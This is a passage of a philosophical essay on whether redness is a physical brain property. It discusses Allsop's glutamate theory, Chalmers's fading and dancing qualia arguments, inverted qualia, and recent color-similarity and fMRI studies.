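Atla raised this difficulty on the *Philosophy Now* forum in May 2020. Atla had no doubt that something in the head, "say glutamate", is the same as redness. But no experiment can show the molecule and the redness side by side. Researchers can only narrow down which molecule goes with which experience, and Atla thought there would still be "infinitely many ways" to explain why they go together. For example, a dualist could say that the molecule has an extra, nonphysical property, while a functionalist could say that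 the molecule matters only for the job it does.

Allsop argued that a match without exceptions would settle the matter, because every theory that failed to produce redness would be false. He then conceded that a dictionary that never failed was only the weakest form of "effing the ineffable", and went on to discuss joining two brains.

He is right about some of the rivals. A theory that places redness in quantum processes inside neurons predicts different results from one that places it in glutamate. Dualism is harder to refute. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) separates two questions. The first is which physical properties experience depends on. The second is whether experience is nothing over and above those properties, or whether a further law of nature connects the two, much as the law of gravity connects mass and attraction. Physicalists and property dualists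 disagree about the second question, but they could agree on every entry in Allsop's dictionary. Allsop told Atla that experiments would show whether redness is "functional", "material" or "dual", but it is hard to see which experiment would distinguish "material" from "dual".

Joining brains wouldn't separate them either. A person connected to someone else would learn what the other's redness is like, which no scanner can show. But they would still have an experience and, separately, a description of some brain tissue.

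Two weeks later Allsop tried a comparison with gravity. People know that gravity exists without knowing why, and this knowledge still lets them "dance in the heavens". Similarly, engineers who knew what had the redness quality could give people new colors, even if nobody knew why it had that quality. His opponent was unpersuaded and said the hard problem was to explain in what sense the quality and the physical thing are identical.

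Levine had considered gravity too. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibers (nerve fibers that philosophers use as a stock example). Before scientists knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes mercury rise in a thermometer, feels warm, and so on. Physics explains how moving molecules push up the mercury and leaves out only the feeling of warmth, which is the original problem again. C-fibers might explain why someone pulls a hand away from a flame, but not why the burn hurts. Levine thought the same of color, because the physical account of seeing a ripe apple doesn't explain why people have that experience rather than the one they have when they look at a cucumber.

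He admitted that explanations have to stop somewhere. As far as he knew, physicists couldn't derive the strength of gravity from any deeper law, and this didn't bother him. But he was bothered by a brute fact about pain, because only highly organized things such as brains seem to have experiences, and he expected whatever happens at that level of organization to follow from simpler things below it.

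This point counts less against Allsop than against most materialists, because he calls redness "elemental". If redness were a basic property of matter, it would be the sort of brute fact that Levine could accept. But glutamate isn't basic. Chemists can explain its behavior from its atoms, and its redness would be a strange exception. Allsop has also told Resch that redness could belong to any of several levels in the brain, including some much further from basic physics than glutamate.

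Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, discussed a proposal that closely resembles Allsop's. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that consciousness is based on waves of activity in the cortex, at 35 to 75 hertz, that bind features such as color and shape into one object. Chalmers was willing to suppose that these waves accompany experience, but he still wanted to know why they give rise to it, and why binding information together should feel like anything. He could ask Allsop both questions, because Allsop defines consciousness as qualities joined by binding. Koch, at least, didn't claim to have answered them. In a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, Koch proposed to "forget about the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings".

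Allsop could reply that "why does this have redness?" is no better a question than "why is there gravity?" That is a reasonable position, similar to one held by property dualists. But it means accepting that the hard problem has no further answer, which is different from solving it in a laboratory.

### Replacing the neurons

Allsop's view of consciousness as a color problem has another source in a long debate about whether redness needs a particular material. Chalmers thinks it doesn't, because he holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. He defines this organization as the number of parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the other parts and on outside input. On this view, silicon chips that affected one another exactly as neurons do would produce the same redness.

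Chalmers first considers a silicon copy of himself that has no experience. Surgeons could turn him into this copy by replacing his neurons with chips one at a time. Either his experience would vanish when they replaced some particular neuron, which would be unlike any known law of nature, or it would fade. If it faded, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, could exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing a tepid pink. Joe would think as clearly as anyone but be wrong about nearly everything he experiences, which Chalmers finds very implausible.

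Joe's case doesn't rule out inverted qualia, because a person whose colors slowly changed into other colors needn't be wrong about how vivid or varied they were. For that Chalmers has a second thought experiment:

1. Assume that he sees red where his silicon copy sees blue, although their organization is the same.
2. Replace his brain a tenth at a time. Ten steps lead from red to blue, so at least one of them must change the color enough for a person to notice.
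3. Take the systems just before and just after that step. They differ only in one circuit, which is neural in the first and silicon in the second.
4. Install a copy of the silicon circuit in the first system's head as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits.
5. Flip the switch back and forth. An apple on the desk turns from red to blue and back again.
6. Both circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain, so the person doesn't exclaim, hesitate or even think that anything has changed.

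Chalmers can't believe that colors could switch back and forth without an attentive, rational person noticing, so he rejects the assumption in the first step. He calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find the result absurd. He thinks introspection could miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before. Allsop can't give this reply, because he insists that people would notice.

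Versions of this argument have circulated on the Extropians' list for years. In May 2021, during a discussion of a video by Steven Lehar, Papaioannou said that it applies to any brain process. In Papaioannou's example, if the brain ran on magic from Zeus, and different magic from Apollo could reproduce its behavior, Apollo's magic would also reproduce its consciousness. Otherwise, a person's consciousness could change radically without anyone noticing, including that person. Papaioannou regarded this as a matter of logic, which is a stronger claim than Chalmers makes. Chalmers allows that dancing qualia may be logically possible and argues only that they don't happen.

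Resch (2021), in *Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?*, supported Papaioannou by arguing that functionalism requires only that the physics the brain uses be computable and that nothing in the brain depend on an infinite amount of information. Resch thought both were true, because no known law of physics is uncomputable and a brain develops from about 700 megabytes of DNA plus whatever comes in through the senses. If so, a computer could in principle emulate a brain's behavior perfectly. Showing that the emulation would also have experiences requires Papaioannou's argument or Chalmers's.

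Allsop (2021) replied to Papaioannou with an analogy. He supposed that the brain builds its knowledge from red and green Lego blocks, joined in some kind of standing wave. The system has to detect when a red block becomes a green one, and has to do so because of the color. If a system carries on as before after the change, it isn't doing what the brain does. He concluded that replacing the parts of such a system one by one was impossible by definition.

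A year later Resch sent the list Chalmers's passage about the switch and asked where the mistake was. Allsop (2022), in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, said that the argument assumes the replacement will work, and predicted that it won't. He expects that when surgeons replace the first pixel's worth of redness with anything else, the patient will report that the redness has gone. In his view, nobody will ever find a substitute, so qualia will not fade or dance, and what remains "simply becomes a color problem".

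This reply is a weaker objection to Chalmers than Allsop seems to think. Chalmers's principle covers only systems with the same organization, so if silicon can't duplicate what neurons do, the principle doesn't apply to silicon. As Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have the right organization. Allsop could therefore accept the principle and still deny that computers experience red.

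It does commit him to something surprising about physics, though. Resch (2022) pointed out the same day that if no computer could do a neuron's job, neurons must do something uncomputable, and asked what it was. He said Allsop could either keep qualia simple and accept new, uncomputable laws, or keep ordinary physics and accept that qualia come from complex organization. Resch preferred the second option, noting that biologists had once explained living things by a simple vital force and then found that the explanation was organization. He also asked whether he had overlooked a third possibility.

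Parts of the brain could depend on one another's physical properties without any uncomputable physics. A computer can predict what a magnet will do, for example, but a chip in the magnet's place won't pick up a nail unless it produces a magnetic field. If the brain works this way, surgeons who replaced parts of it with ordinary chips would fail, as Allsop predicts. But a computer could still simulate the whole brain and use the results to control a robot body, and the robot would talk about its redness just as a person does. Allsop would have to say that the robot was mistaken, as he already says about chatbots.

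So the functionalists must assume that people are reliable about large changes in their own experience, and Allsop must assume that redness does something in the brain that no substitute could do. His assumption is testable, at least in principle. If a patient with a replaced circuit looked at a strawberry and said that nothing had changed, his prediction would be wrong. If patients kept saying that the redness had gone, even when engineers had carefully copied everything known about the neurons, he would have a good case.

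Neither result would solve the hard problem. Allsop lists fading and dancing qualia among the "hard problem" contradictions, but they are consequences of one view about what experience depends on. Chalmers thinks the replacement would succeed, and he still thinks there is a hard problem. He ends his paper by saying that even if organization determines every experience, experience may still be something more than organization.

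### Could anyone detect an inversion?

John Locke described inverted colors in 1689, with the example of a violet that gives one person the idea that a marigold gives another. He thought nobody could ever detect such a difference, since people can't enter each other's bodies to see how things appear there. Allsop's neural ponytail is meant to let them do almost exactly that, but less drastic methods might also work.

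One reason is that human color experience is lopsided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains that the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. Someone with blue and yellow swapped, but otherwise normal color vision, would therefore say that the most vivid "blue" was lighter than the most vivid "yellow", and other people would notice. Swapping red and green avoids that problem, but people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so a careful test could still reveal the swap.

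Ned Block suggested that an undetectable inversion could occur in creatures much like us whose color experience has no such irregularities. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon replied that every possible range of color experience must be irregular somewhere. Allsop doesn't need an undetectable inversion, since he wants scientists to detect inversions. But the irregularities complicate his stock sentence, because two people whose redness and greenness were swapped might sometimes disagree about colors.

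People do differ in smaller ways in how they see color. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to pick the green that looked neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometers, so one person's pure green could look distinctly bluish to another.

The color study that LaForge sent to Allsop in June 2025 was an attempt to compare these patterns of similarity on a large scale. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, wanted to avoid assuming that a red patch produces the same experience in everyone. They pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and turned each pool into a map in which colors that looked similar lay close together. Then they removed the color labels and had a computer fit one map to another by distances alone. Apart from a smoothing term, it looked for the match that made this sum as small as possible:

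$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here D is the distance between two colors on the first map, D′ is the distance between two colors on the second, and Γ is the probability that a color on one corresponds to a color on the other. If red is far from green and near pink on one map, the program looks for a color with a similar pattern of distances on the other. The researchers restored the labels only afterward, to see how often the program had matched a color with itself. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

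| Groups compared | Correct color is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Color-blind with color-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with color-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The program could do this only because the maps are lopsided. On a symmetrical map, red would fit green's place as well as its own. The method could in principle detect a simple red-green swap, but this study couldn't have found one in an individual. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and the researchers estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. Any volunteers with inverted colors would also have been scattered randomly between the groups and would hardly have affected the match.

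Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they give a language model as an example. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, members of the same team found that color similarities from GPT-4 could be aligned with those of people with typical color vision, though not with those of color-blind people. They don't conclude that GPT-4 sees colors, and the philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*.

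LaForge had thought the method might make asking whether an AI can see color the same as asking whether it understands language. Allsop replied that an intelligence with only words could model color qualities without knowing what the words stand for. Many others agree. According to Ross, Sydney Shoemaker, a functionalist about much of the mind, concluded that similarities between colors don't settle what any single color is like, and instead identified the individual qualities with physical properties of the brain. Shoemaker's view, published in 1982, is very close to Allsop's theory.

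Anyone who shares that view will want to look at brains, where Allsop's complaint about giving each subject a separate map is partly out of date. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, ran something like the experiment Santostasi had proposed to Allsop. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows, and used those recordings to predict which color a person was seeing. The predictions worked across people because each visual area responds more strongly to certain colors in certain places, and these large-scale patterns are much the same from one brain to the next. This also eases the worry that fMRI would blur all the color-sensitive neurons together.

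Bannert told Technology Networks, in *Do we all see red the same way*, that researchers still can't say one person's red looks the same as another's. The result should mean more for Allsop, because his dictionary requires the same physical process to have the same quality in everyone. Brains that respond alike would then be evidence of similar redness, and widespread inversion would look less likely. The evidence is weak, though, because all 15 people had normal color vision and a group that small could easily include nobody with a rare inversion. fMRI also doesn't identify the chemicals involved. If one person's brain used glutamate where another's used glycine, their scans might look the same, but Allsop would say that only one of them was seeing red.
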